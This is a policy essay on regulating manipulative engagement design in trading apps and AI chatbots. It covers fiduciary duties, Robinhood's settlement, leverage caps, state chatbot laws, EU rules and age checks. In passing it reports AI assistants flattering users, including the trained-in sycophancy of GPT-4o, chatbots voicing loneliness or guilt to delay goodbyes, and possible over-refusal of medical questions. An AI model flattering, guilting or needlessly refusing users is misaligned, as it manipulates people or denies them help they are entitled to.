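Legal scholars have proposed a broader duty that would apply whatever the subject of the conversation. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because people give them sensitive information and can't easily check how they use it. He concluded that these companies should not use the information against their users. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to AI assistants. It calls a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimize conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible, and prioritize the user's interests.

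*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes forbidding companies to process data or design tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Including design makes this duty broader than Balkin's original concern with information. That matters for AI assistants because they can flatter someone into a bad investment without misusing any personal data.

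That difference also appears in legislation. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in Congress in 2018, includes a duty of loyalty for online services. It would stop a company from using identifying data to benefit itself at a user's expense if this would cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or be unexpected and highly offensive. The duty could cover an assistant that used a person's known gambling habit to sell options. It probably would not cover the warm reply in the savings case, which relied only on the question. A 2025 North Carolina bill, *AI Chatbots – Licensing/Safety/Privacy*, comes closer to covering that reply because it would forbid platforms to design chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests.

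### Objections and replies

Brokers have had to act in a customer's "best interest" since the federal rule took effect, although the rule doesn't define the term. Instead, it sets out what they must consider and which conflicts they must deal with. The same approach could address critics' objection that there is no single measure of a user's interest. A person may want encouragement from an assistant today and wish next month that it had been blunt, and two people with the same savings may have good reasons to take different risks. Benthall and Shekman (2023) suggest a similar process in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, where the designer identifies whom the system serves, assesses their interests in that setting, and then builds for loyalty and care.

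This reply is convincing for questions about money, where a broker can ask about income, debts and plans, but less convincing for a question about leaving a partner. For questions like that, a narrower duty not to train on signals known to make answers worse would be easier to enforce, because the developer would not have to know what each user ought to do.

Another worry is that a duty to protect users would make assistants paternalistic. They might lecture people about options or refuse to discuss investing. Refusing would deprive people of useful help, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that people made somewhat better decisions with a flattering assistant than with none. However, the law can set standards for advice without restricting the user's choices. The assistant could explain that the options may expire worthless, ask when the user needs the money, and then help place the order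 if the user still wants to buy them. The law should judge whether the advice was honest and careful, and leave the decision to the user.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. Balkin's argument relied on the government's greater freedom to regulate what professionals tell their clients. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, although it allowed rules on professional conduct that affect speech incidentally. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's replies were speech.

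A fine for agreeing with a user's political opinion would clearly be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A requirement to test for harmful financial advice, or to remove a training reward that causes it, should be easier to defend because it concerns how a company makes its product. The developer could still argue that how a model talks is an editorial choice, so even this narrower duty would probably be challenged in court.

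In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and Pozen argue that directors of most large American technology companies could face a conflict if loyalty to users reduced profits, because they owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must pursue profits within the law, and that a fiduciary duty to users would be part of that law. Investment advisers already owe duties to their clients, even though they are often companies with shareholders too.

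Khan and Pozen also doubt that such a duty could work at a company whose revenue depends on the conduct it forbids. The company would have to change its business, or regulators would have to interpret the duty so weakly that the company could carry on as before. This is a good reason to be skeptical of the duty for a companion app that earns more from longer conversations. It is a weaker reason for an assistant that people pay for to get work done, because removing a reward for flattery might cost the developer little.

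A human adviser may have a hundred clients, while a popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users. Software can easily ask each user a few questions, so individual care is still possible at that scale, but enforcing the rules one conversation at a time is impractical. If a million people a month asked an assistant about a risky investment and it wrongly encouraged 2 percent of them, it would give 20,000 bad answers a month, far too many to investigate individually. But an auditor who sampled 2,000 of those conversations would expect to find about 40 bad answers, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The Consumer Duty's reliance on testing and outcomes is therefore a better model for a general assistant than a rule that judges each recommendation separately.

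Scale also creates a risk that loyalty to each user would not remove. Foster and Sherman warn that agents trained on similar data could make the same trades at the same time and increase volatility. Even if each agent had a sound reason to sell a falling stock for its customer, all the customers could get a worse price because so many agents sold at once.

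## Banning particular design features

To enforce a design ban, a regulator only has to prove that the firm used the forbidden feature. It doesn't need to prove a conflict of interest, a broken duty or a customer's loss. The ban is hard to word, though. If it names confetti, a firm can switch to fireworks. A ban on "celebrating trades" would cover the fireworks, but it might also cover a green tick that only tells customers their order went through.

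### The terms Robinhood accepted

In its January 2024 settlement with the Massachusetts Securities Division, Robinhood agreed to six terms on its app's design. The terms apply only to Massachusetts customers, who held about 487,000 accounts just before the state's first complaint. The table gives examples of what each term covers and what it probably leaves out.

| Term | Covers | Probably leaves out |
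| --- | --- | --- |
| No confetti "or other celebratory imagery directly tied to frequency of trading" | Confetti after a first trade, or a trophy for a 50th | Fireworks after a first options trade, or a congratulatory sound |
| No emojis in "the life-cycle of a transaction" | A rocket emoji on an order confirmation | A drawing of a rocket |
| No tapping to move up a waitlist | Tapping a picture of a debit card | Moving up by inviting friends |
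| No generalized push notifications that highlight particular lists | A message to new customers linking to "Top Movers" | An email, a banner inside the app or a personalized notification |
| No features that mimic games of chance | Scratch-off tickets and probably prize wheels | A random reward with no game attached |
| A notice on lists based on Robinhood's data | The "100 Most Popular" list | The list itself, which can stay where it was |

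The emoji term is the most precise, since anyone can search the app's text for emojis, but it may be the least useful. The Ontario and British trials didn't test emojis. The two emojis the state described in its order also appeared in messages to people who had just funded their accounts, arguably before any transaction began.

The order bans Robinhood's confetti by name, but bans other imagery only if it is "directly tied" to how often a customer trades. The confetti fell after a customer's first trade, which has little to do with frequency, so the order could allow a different animation at the same moment. A better term would forbid any image, sound or message that congratulates a customer for placing a trade. That would cover fireworks but still let a broker award a badge for a diversified portfolio.

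The term on notifications covers only "generalized" messages, so it could encourage Robinhood to send each customer a stock tip based on that person's holdings, which would be worse. It also does not cover price alerts, despite Moss's evidence that they prompt trading.

The required notice on lists states that a ranking comes from Robinhood's data and does not directly reflect the overall market, but it doesn't mention that popularity is a poor reason to buy a stock.

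Points for trading don't appear in the order, though they had a clear effect in both the Ontario and British trials. The omission is understandable because a settlement deals with what one firm did. A rule for a whole industry should start with the features that have the strongest evidence against them.

### What the apps introduced next

Robinhood had dropped most of the disputed features by early 2022, so the order mainly stops it from bringing them back. In 2021 it replaced the confetti with other animations, such as floating geometric shapes, that marked customers' milestones. It also removed the scratch-off ticket from its free-stock offer and later let customers choose which company's shares to take, but the value of the reward was still random, between $5 and $200.

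The larger changes came from new products. In October 2024, Robinhood began selling event contracts, which pay a fixed amount if a specified event happens. The first were on the presidential election. By March 2025 customers could bet on college basketball, and that month Massachusetts subpoenaed the company about those contracts. A customer who pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a team wins is much closer to gambling than one who scratches a picture to reveal a free share. But the settlement deals with features that mimic games of chance, and an event contract is a product rather than a feature.

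In September 2025 the company announced Robinhood Social, a feed where customers can follow other people's verified trades. No term of the order clearly covers it, though the OSC's second experiment found that a social feed and copyable trades both steered people toward the promoted stocks.

The settlement probably didn't cause these changes, because competitors were making similar ones. Webull also began selling event contracts in 2025, and eToro had offered copy trading for years. Robinhood's settlement didn't apply to either company, so both could have used confetti.

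### Caps on leverage and bans on bonuses

European regulators had more success with CFDs, where they could set a numerical limit. From August 2018, ESMA capped leverage for ordinary investors at 30 to 1 for major currencies, 20 to 1 for gold and major stock indices, 5 to 1 for individual shares and 2 to 1 for cryptoassets. Some brokers had previously offered 200 to 1 or more. At 200 to 1, a price move of half a percent against a customer can wipe out their stake, compared with about 3.3 percent at 30 to 1.

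ESMA also required brokers to start closing a customer's positions once the money backing them fell to half the required minimum, and it limited customers' losses to the money in their accounts. A broker can't get around a cap on leverage by redesigning a screen, and the regulator can check compliance from account records.

The evidence on leverage caps is better than that on any of the six Massachusetts terms. Pelster found that overall risk-taking fell among the European customers subject to the new rules. Heimer and Simsek (2019), in *Should retail investors' leverage be limited?*, studied a similar American cap on currency trading that took effect in 2010. Trading volume fell by 23 percent, and high-leverage traders' losses by 40 percent, relative to unaffected traders. When the FCA made Britain's version of the European measures permanent in 2019, it forecast that they would save customers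 £267 million to £451 million a year.

The European measures also banned bonuses for opening a CFD account or trading. A broker could no longer offer, for example, £500 of trading credit to customers who deposited £500, on condition that they traded a certain amount before withdrawing the credit. The ban also covered non-cash benefits, such as a tablet computer. It exempted research and information tools, which a broker could plausibly use to attract customers without pushing them to trade.

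In October 2023 Britain extended this approach to cryptoassets. The FCA banned bonuses for new customers and for referring friends, and required people investing through a firm for the first time to wait 24 hours before buying. Because the FCA introduced these rules together with new risk warnings and checks on customers, it is hard to isolate the effect of the ban or the waiting period.

The bonus ban applies only to certain products, so an app that sells both shares and cryptoassets can still attract customers with a free share, then show them Bitcoin once they have an account. The cooling-off period is harder to avoid because it applies at the point of purchase, however the app attracted the customer.

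### California's clause on unpredictable rewards

The closest attempt to ban an engagement technique in chatbots was a clause in California's SB 243, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots. The July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

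The first part targets unpredictable rewards, like those that give a slot machine player a reason to try once more. The committee thought the clause would cover unsolicited messages such as "I miss you", which some companion apps send to inactive users.

But it is unclear what counts as a reward in a conversation. If only coins or unlockable pictures count, the clause is narrow and easy to enforce. If compliments also count, almost every chatbot gives rewards at unpredictable intervals, because its replies vary. The second part is broader still, because even a chatbot that asks "What happened next?" is encouraging a response.

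In the Ontario experiment, points for trading made people trade more even though the points didn't depend on chance, so unpredictability may be the wrong feature to ban. A clearer clause would forbid operators from giving points, gifts or unlockable content for sending messages or returning each day, whether or not the rewards are random.

Trade groups focused on the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, which included being able to meet "a user's social needs". They asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews would qualify. The committee replied that it normally would not, because social needs meant the kind of belonging people get from friends, partners and family. But the committee wanted the bill to cover general chatbots when people form such attachments to them.

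Legislators removed the rewards clause before the final vote. Assembly amendments significantly narrowed the bill and also eliminated outside audits, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a protocol for suicidal users, a notice where someone might mistake the chatbot for a person, and extra protections for known minors, but it doesn't restrict engagement techniques. The head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

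Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct, including putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Newsom thought the bill's prohibitions were broad enough to amount to a ban on children using conversational bots. His concern was reasonable, because a developer can make a model validate false beliefs less often but can hardly promise that it is incapable of doing so.

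*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed a law in September 2026 limiting how long minors can talk to chatbots. OpenAI supported the law. Like a leverage cap, a time limit works even if no one has identified the technique that holds the user's attention. It is also crude, because it treats an hour of algebra with a chatbot the same as an hour with one designed to seem lonely.

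### Washington's list of manipulative techniques

Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both laws restrict manipulative engagement techniques more than California's SB 243 does (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

The version of Washington's bill that passed the House, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lists eight techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prohibit. The restriction applies if the operator knows that the user is a minor, or if the chatbot is directed to minors:

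- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"
- romance
- simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, use the chatbot less or delete the account
- outputs designed to isolate the user from family and friends or make the user emotionally dependent
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
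- statements designed to discourage breaks, or suggestions that the user needs to return frequently
- asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship

The Senate amended the bill, but the enacted law still covers romance and purchases, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Several of these items are clear enough for an auditor to test. If a user types "I have to go" and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely, it has used the fourth technique. The item on praise is much harder to apply because someone has to decide how much praise is excessive and whether it was "designed" to have the forbidden effect. Training rewarded the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, though no one at OpenAI designed it.

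The list also shows that a ban can easily miss the most effective version of a technique. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. That hint expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt. A state could argue that it discourages taking a break, but the operator could answer that the bill concerns techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, and that the hint only prolongs a conversation.

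As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* required operators to "prohibit" the techniques outright. The House softened this to "reasonable measures to prohibit". A flat prohibition makes sense for confetti, which Robinhood can delete, but a language model will occasionally break the rule however carefully the operator trains it. If a chatbot had a million conversations a day with minors and produced a forbidden sentence in one of every 10,000, it would violate a flat prohibition 100 times a day.

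The softer wording is fairer, but it makes a design ban much less attractive. The state now has to examine the operator's tests and training to show that its measures were unreasonable. For generated text, a design ban therefore starts to resemble a duty of care.

### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that SB 243's rewards clause restricted speech and would face strict scrutiny in court. Under that test, the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The EFF doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify stopping all users, especially adults, from having this kind of conversation.

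The objection is strongest against rules that depend on what the chatbot expresses, such as a ban on romance. People have long paid for romantic fiction, and a chatbot's declaration of love may be part of a story the user asked for. Limiting the rule to minors weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

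Many engagement features can be regulated without regard to their message. A rule against sending notifications that the user didn't request applies whatever the notifications say, and a ban on rewards for daily use concerns how the product works. When a chatbot says it will suffer if the user leaves, a state could argue that the company is making a misleading commercial claim, since it profits from longer conversations. Misleading commercial speech gets little free-speech protection, though a company might answer that its users know the character is fictional.

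California's law on "addictive feeds" restricts personalized social media feeds for minors. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law take effect while the case continued, but it blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default, which shows that courts can block even a rule about screen layout. Massachusetts avoided this problem because Robinhood agreed to its terms, so no court has ruled on whether a state could impose them.

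A ban on design features can also be too broad. Another law that Newsom signed in September 2026 requires social media companies to either stop offering "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or bar those users from their platforms. Lecher reports that the EFF argued the definition was so broad that the law would amount to a social media ban for that age group. A company that can't tell which features the law allows may decide that excluding those users is safest.

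### Europe's broader bans

The European Union has tried to avoid listing every technique. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

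A regulator doesn't have to prove that an engineer meant to distort anyone's behavior, because the effect is enough. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission recognizes that a system can learn manipulative techniques by itself, for instance when training on human feedback rewards them. That closely matches one danger of approval tuning.

The requirement of significant harm limits the ban. An AI companion that learned a user was in debt and pressed that person to keep buying it gifts might well be banned. A chatbot that delayed users' goodbyes by a minute or two almost certainly would not be, even if it did so to millions of people, unless the regulator could show that the delays led to more serious harm.

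The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would set a lower threshold. Article 10 would forbid companies to design or operate online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", even without proof of significant harm, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Companies could face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so the text may change. If they adopt it as proposed, companies would have 12 months to comply after it enters into force.

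The proposal deals with substitution in two useful ways. An annex blacklists particular patterns, and the Commission could add to that list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 29 would also forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules on digital fairness. This would make it much riskier for an app to replace confetti animations with fireworks.

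Sibony and colleagues also note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the EU consumer law term for choices that companies may not unfairly distort. A chatbot that manipulates someone into staying could therefore break the rules even if the user spends no money. It is less clear whether the "interface" under Article 10 includes the chatbot's words. A hidden exit button is obviously part of the interface, but a company could argue that text the model generates is content.

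The Commission's treatment of addictive design has drawn criticism from both sides. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and a separate one on children's safety are the first to use the term in the operative provisions of EU legislation. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover a gripping novel.

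The point about definitions is fair, but a rule doesn't have to depend on diagnosing addiction. The test can be whether a design works against something the user has asked for. For example, some companion chatbots press users to stay after they say goodbye, which a novel can't do when its reader closes it.

Digital rights advocates think the proposal is too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, says it would give users an off switch for addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal as a whole still leaves too much responsibility with users. An off switch helps people who already know that a feature is a problem for them, and they may be a small minority. Existing EU guidance on protecting children online is firmer. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists push notifications and streaks (counts of consecutive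 days of use that reset after a missed day) among the features that platforms should disable by default. Users who want these features have to turn them on.

### Which AI practices a rule can name

The easiest practices to ban are those most like Robinhood's features, because the company builds them into the app. The table starts with these and ends with practices that depend on the model's own words.

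| Practice | Possible rule | How to check | Likely substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streaks | No counter or reward that a user loses by missing a day | Use the app for a week | Weekly goals |
| Unprompted messages | No message from the chatbot unless the user scheduled or requested it | Inspect the log of sent messages | A permission buried in the sign-up screens |
| Paying to keep the relationship | No request for money tied to the chatbot's affection or memory | Review purchase screens and sampled conversations | Vague hints about what paying users get |
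| Guilt-laden goodbyes | No expression of hurt, need or abandonment after the user says goodbye | Say goodbye many times and count the replies that break the rule | A hint at something interesting |
| Hints after a goodbye | No new topic or offer after the user says goodbye | The same test | A hint just before the user is likely to leave |
| Sycophancy | A limit on how often the assistant endorses a user's mistake | Measure the rate across many conversations | Flattery on topics outside the test |

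Unprompted messages are probably the best feature to ban first. Regulators could check compliance using the company's logs, which record every message it sent, and the ban would not restrict the conversation itself. It would still allow a reminder to take medicine if the user had asked for one.

It should be possible to judge compliance with a rule on goodbyes from only the user's clear statement that they are leaving and the chatbot's next reply. The rule should make an exception for emergencies, so that a chatbot can offer a crisis line to someone who says goodbye in a way that suggests suicide. Because a model's replies vary, the rule also needs a permitted failure rate, such as one in 200.

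Sycophancy can't be banned by name because agreeing with people is often correct. "Great idea" is good feedback on a great idea. A regulator would have to define the offense as a rate above a limit, and allow for chance in the test. If the limit is *L* and the test covers *n* conversations, the regulator could act only when the measured rate exceeds

$$L + 1.645 \sqrt{\frac{L(1-L)}{n}}$$

An assistant exactly at the limit would then fail about one test in 20 by chance. With a limit of 10 percent and 2,000 conversations, the regulator would act on a measured rate above 11.1 percent, and would catch an assistant with a true rate of 13 percent about 99 times out of 100. With only 200 conversations, it would need a measured rate above 13.5 percent to act, and would miss that same assistant more often than not.

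The right limit depends on the subject. ESMA allowed leverage of 30 to 1 on major currencies but only 2 to 1 on cryptoassets because crypto prices move much more. A regulator could similarly tolerate a 10 percent rate when users are wrong about film trivia but only 1 or 2 percent when they are wrong about medicine doses. Developers might respond by making their assistants refuse medical questions, so the regulator would need to measure refusals in the same test and limit those too.

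## Restricting who may use the riskier product

Unlike a design ban, which treats every customer alike, an access rule lets some people use a risky product and keeps others out. Such a rule makes sense if the product is useful to some people and dangerous to others. American brokers have long worked under one for options, and Robinhood's record shows how easily it can fail.

### What a broker must check

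Under the requirements set out in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15*, a broker must specifically approve each customer for options trading before accepting an options order. This duty applies whether or not the broker recommends anything, so it applied to Robinhood.

The broker must try to learn the customer's age, finances, objectives, knowledge and investment experience, and then decide whether options are appropriate. It can approve some kinds of trade and not others. A customer who only buys options can lose no more than the purchase price, but one who sells a right to buy shares at $105 without owning any could have to buy them at $160, losing $55 a share. A qualified supervisor must approve the account, and the broker must later check that the customer's trades fit the approval.

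Verification is the weak point. The broker must give the customer a chance to correct the information it holds, and if the customer doesn't object, the information counts as verified. This catches a broker's typing error, but not a customer who exaggerated to qualify.

### Approval by software

The Massachusetts Securities Division found that Robinhood used software to approve customers for options trading, under criteria that a supervisor had signed off on, with limited manual spot checks afterwards. Until September 2020, customers seeking the lowest level of options trading needed a margin account, which allows borrowing, and a medium or high tolerance for risk. They also needed some investment experience, some options experience, or more than four completed orders. A complete beginner who claimed a medium tolerance for risk could therefore qualify after five small stock purchases.

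The software didn't reliably apply even these criteria. It approved customers who reported a low tolerance for risk, and customers under 21 who claimed more than three years of options experience, although they would have had to start trading as minors. It also approved people minutes after rejecting them, without any further check.

Massachusetts officials found more than 600 customers in the state who should not have qualified by Robinhood's own standards, according to CBS News' *Alex Kearns died thinking he owed hundreds of thousands*. If the officials found most of the improper approvals, about 99 percent of the state's roughly 71,744 approvals met those standards, even though most of the approved customers reported little or no investment experience. The standards would then have been a bigger problem than the software's mistakes.

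In June 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. The total of about $70 million was the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. FINRA found that Robinhood's "option account approval bots" had approved thousands of customers for options trading who failed the company's own criteria or whose answers should have raised doubts. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

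The penalty also covered misleading information, system outages and tens of thousands of customer complaints that Robinhood had failed to report. FINRA tied the restitution to losses from the misleading information and the outages. It announced no separate payment for customers the bots should have turned away, perhaps because it is hard to know what those customers would otherwise have done with their money.

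### Alex Kearns

Alex Kearns, a 20-year-old college student, died by suicide in June 2020 after Robinhood's app appeared to show that he owed $730,000. He had opened his account before finishing high school. CBS News reported that his parents knew he traded stocks, but not that Robinhood had approved him to trade options.

He had been selling some puts and buying others in combination. A put is an option to sell shares at a set price. Suppose a customer sells puts that could oblige them to buy 1,000 shares at $100, and buys puts that let them sell 1,000 shares at $95. If the other party uses the $100 puts, the customer has to pay $100,000, and the account can show a huge deficit. But the customer now owns the shares and can sell them for $95,000, so the trade can lose at most $5,000, ignoring what the options cost.

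On June 11, Robinhood restricted Kearns's account. At 3:26 the next morning, it sent him an automated email demanding more than $170,000 within days. Kearns emailed the company three times to ask whether the puts he had bought covered the ones he had sold, and received an automated reply. He died later that day. The day after, Robinhood sent another automated email saying that he had met the demand. His family's lawyers believe he may have owed nothing.

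His parents sued Robinhood for wrongful death (Pettersson, 2021, *Robinhood sued by parents of trader who killed himself*), and the two sides later settled. Without naming Kearns, FINRA found that Robinhood had shown an inaccurate negative cash balance to a customer who died that month. FINRA also noted that the customer had turned margin "off" and could not understand how he had come to use it.

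A stricter approval process might have kept Kearns out of these trades, though his suicide should not be attributed to one approval decision. An accurate display or a prompt answer from a person could also have shown him what he actually owed. A rule about who may use a product therefore needs to be paired with help for the people it lets in.

### What changed, and what didn't

A week after Kearns's death, Robinhood's *Commitments to Improving our Options Offering* (2020) said the company was considering stricter criteria for Level 3, which includes the kind of trade he had made. In September, the company introduced financial criteria and revised the experience requirements for that level (Robinhood, 2020). It also added a lesson on combined trades and guidance for customers in Kearns's position. The company later said it had reviewed options accounts every month since April 2020 and downgraded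 those that no longer qualified (Robinhood, 2021).

The lower level was still easy to reach. In February 2021, a CBS reporter answered "none" to the app's question about investing experience, and the app refused access to options. It then asked whether the reporter wanted to update the answer, and gave access when the reporter changed it to "not much".

A customer who can try again will eventually pass almost any test. Take a quiz of three true-or-false questions that requires a perfect score. Someone who guesses has a one in eight chance of passing, but with five independent attempts the chance is

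$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^5 \approx 49\%$$

An applicant who remembers which answers failed will do better on the next attempt. Questions about experience are easier to game than a quiz, because the applicant can guess which answers the broker wants.

Having a person review the application doesn't necessarily help. Fidelity had a supervisor review each application after its software had screened it, but still approved customers who had submitted successive applications with materially different answers, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options*. The supervisor needs to see the earlier answers and have a reason to care about them.

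Brokers often have a financial reason not to restrict who trades options. Options now produce about two-thirds of all the payment for order flow that brokers receive, according to the SEC's *Roundtable on Options Market Structure* (2026), a collection of staff data. A broker that rejects a customer loses that revenue, and it pays for a wrong approval only if a regulator notices.

The basic approval rule has not changed. FINRA's 2021 notice reminded brokers of existing requirements, and a FINRA representative described the same rule at the SEC's roundtable in April 2026. The SEC's chair said the roundtable did not signal any immediate rulemaking, according to Katten's *Navigating the Future of US Options Markets*.

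Another access rule, from FINRA, required people who frequently bought and sold the same investment within a day to keep at least $25,000 in their account. Customers couldn't meet that requirement by changing their answers on a form, but it used wealth as a proxy for understanding. FINRA (2026) defended a proposal to replace it with standards based on the risk an account takes on during the day.

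Robinhood's *Options Trading*, a policy statement from July 2026, objects to restricting options to "the wealthy few". It presents options as a way to manage risk and earn income, and points customers to the company's educational material. Its example is the protective put, which lets someone who owns a share sell it at a set price if the market falls. This is a legitimate use, and a minimum balance would exclude many people who might want it.

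Much of the growth has been in options traded on the day they expire, which rose from 19.6 percent of all options volume at the start of 2022 to 28 percent by 2025, according to the SEC's staff. When market makers are excluded, individual customers accounted for 73.5 percent of trading on expiration day in December 2025, compared with 54.3 percent on other days. Some of them were surely hedging, as speakers at the roundtable argued, but the discussion also included a warning that these options cause much more churn in ordinary investors' accounts.

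The growth doesn't seem to come from beginners. From mid-2022 through 2023, between 25,000 and 44,000 individual customers traded options for the first time each month, and by late 2024 the monthly number had fallen below 30,000. Robinhood customers traded 224.8 million options contracts in April 2026, up 34 percent from a year earlier, while the number of funded customers rose by only 7 percent, so contracts per funded customer rose by about 26 percent. A check at sign-up can't do much about people who qualified years ago and now trade more, so the later reviews matter.

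### Asking users how old they are

The most common access rules for AI assistants concern age. The protections for minors in California's and Washington's chatbot laws, and California's limit on how long minors may chat, depend on working out who is a minor.

Asking for a date of birth is the cheapest way to check age, but it has the same weakness as Robinhood's question about experience. A child who is rejected can sign up again with an earlier birth year. Research for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile were registered as 18 or older.

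A rule that applies only when the operator *knows* a user's age makes this worse, because a company that asks once and looks no further can say it didn't know. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, partly deals with the problem. As signed, it requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at account setup and to pass an age bracket to apps. A developer that receives the bracket is then treated as knowing it. A parent who sets up a child's phone can answer once for every app, and the child can't change the answer in each one. But the law doesn't require proof of age, so it won't help much if the child sets up the phone.

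As introduced in October 2025, the GUARD Act, a stricter bill in the US Senate, would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age with more than a typed birth date and to bar minors from AI companions.

### Predicting age

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when and how the person usually uses it, and the age they gave. If the model classifies someone as probably under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as sexual roleplay and graphic violence. OpenAI's policy is to apply the restricted version when it is unsure of someone's age. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or, in some cases, an identity document.

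Estimating age from behavior is harder to get around than a form because users can't simply edit months of behavior. But it can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. That figure is of limited use without the share of adults classified as minors, since a company can lower either error rate by accepting more of the other error.

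The table shows the trade-off for a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. The error rates are invented.

| | Lenient cutoff | Strict cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minors treated as adults | 30,000 (30%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Adults treated as minors | 9,000 (1%) | 90,000 (10%) |
| Share of restricted users who are adults | 11% | 49% |

With the strict cutoff, nearly half the people restricted would be adults, even though the system judges 90 percent of adults correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those adults lose. Going without violent stories for a day is a minor loss, but adults have more reason to object if they must send a company their photograph before they can get frank information about sexual health.

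Software that estimates age from photographs also can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software and reported in 2024 that the average error on visa photos had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 over a decade. The errors were almost always larger for women's faces. A company can require an estimated age of at least, say, 25, but then many people between 18 and 24 will need to show identification.

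Collecting identification creates a privacy risk. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to dispute an age decision. The danger is greater with an assistant because people tell it things they wouldn't post. A sensible rule would require a separate company to check the document, tell the developer only whether the user is over 18, and delete the image.

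Like the broker, the developer may lose users by restricting them, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient cutoff. A regulator should therefore require an outside tester to measure both error rates on people whose ages are known, with separate figures for users close to 18. The tester should also try failing the check, changing an answer and applying again, as the CBS reporter did.

### Parents and bans for minors

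OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off features such as memory and voice. The parent can't normally read the teenager's conversations. Either one can end the link, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

These controls help families who set them up, but a teenager can avoid them by using a second account or another chatbot. Parents also need to know what the riskier product is. Kearns was an adult, and his father had talked to him about investing responsibly, but they discussed stocks. A parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework tool may not realize that a teenager can use it as a companion.

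Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, after lawsuits over harm to young users. A complete ban is simpler than deciding which replies are safe for a 15-year-old. But it makes every mistake about a user's age more serious, and it cuts off lonely teenagers who were getting some comfort from the app. Researchers could follow users who lose access to learn more about how it affects them.

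### Limits for users in distress

Distress is harder to screen for than age, which changes predictably. Distress can begin in an adult who has used an assistant happily for a year, so no check at sign-up can detect it. New York's companion law, like California's SB 243, therefore requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

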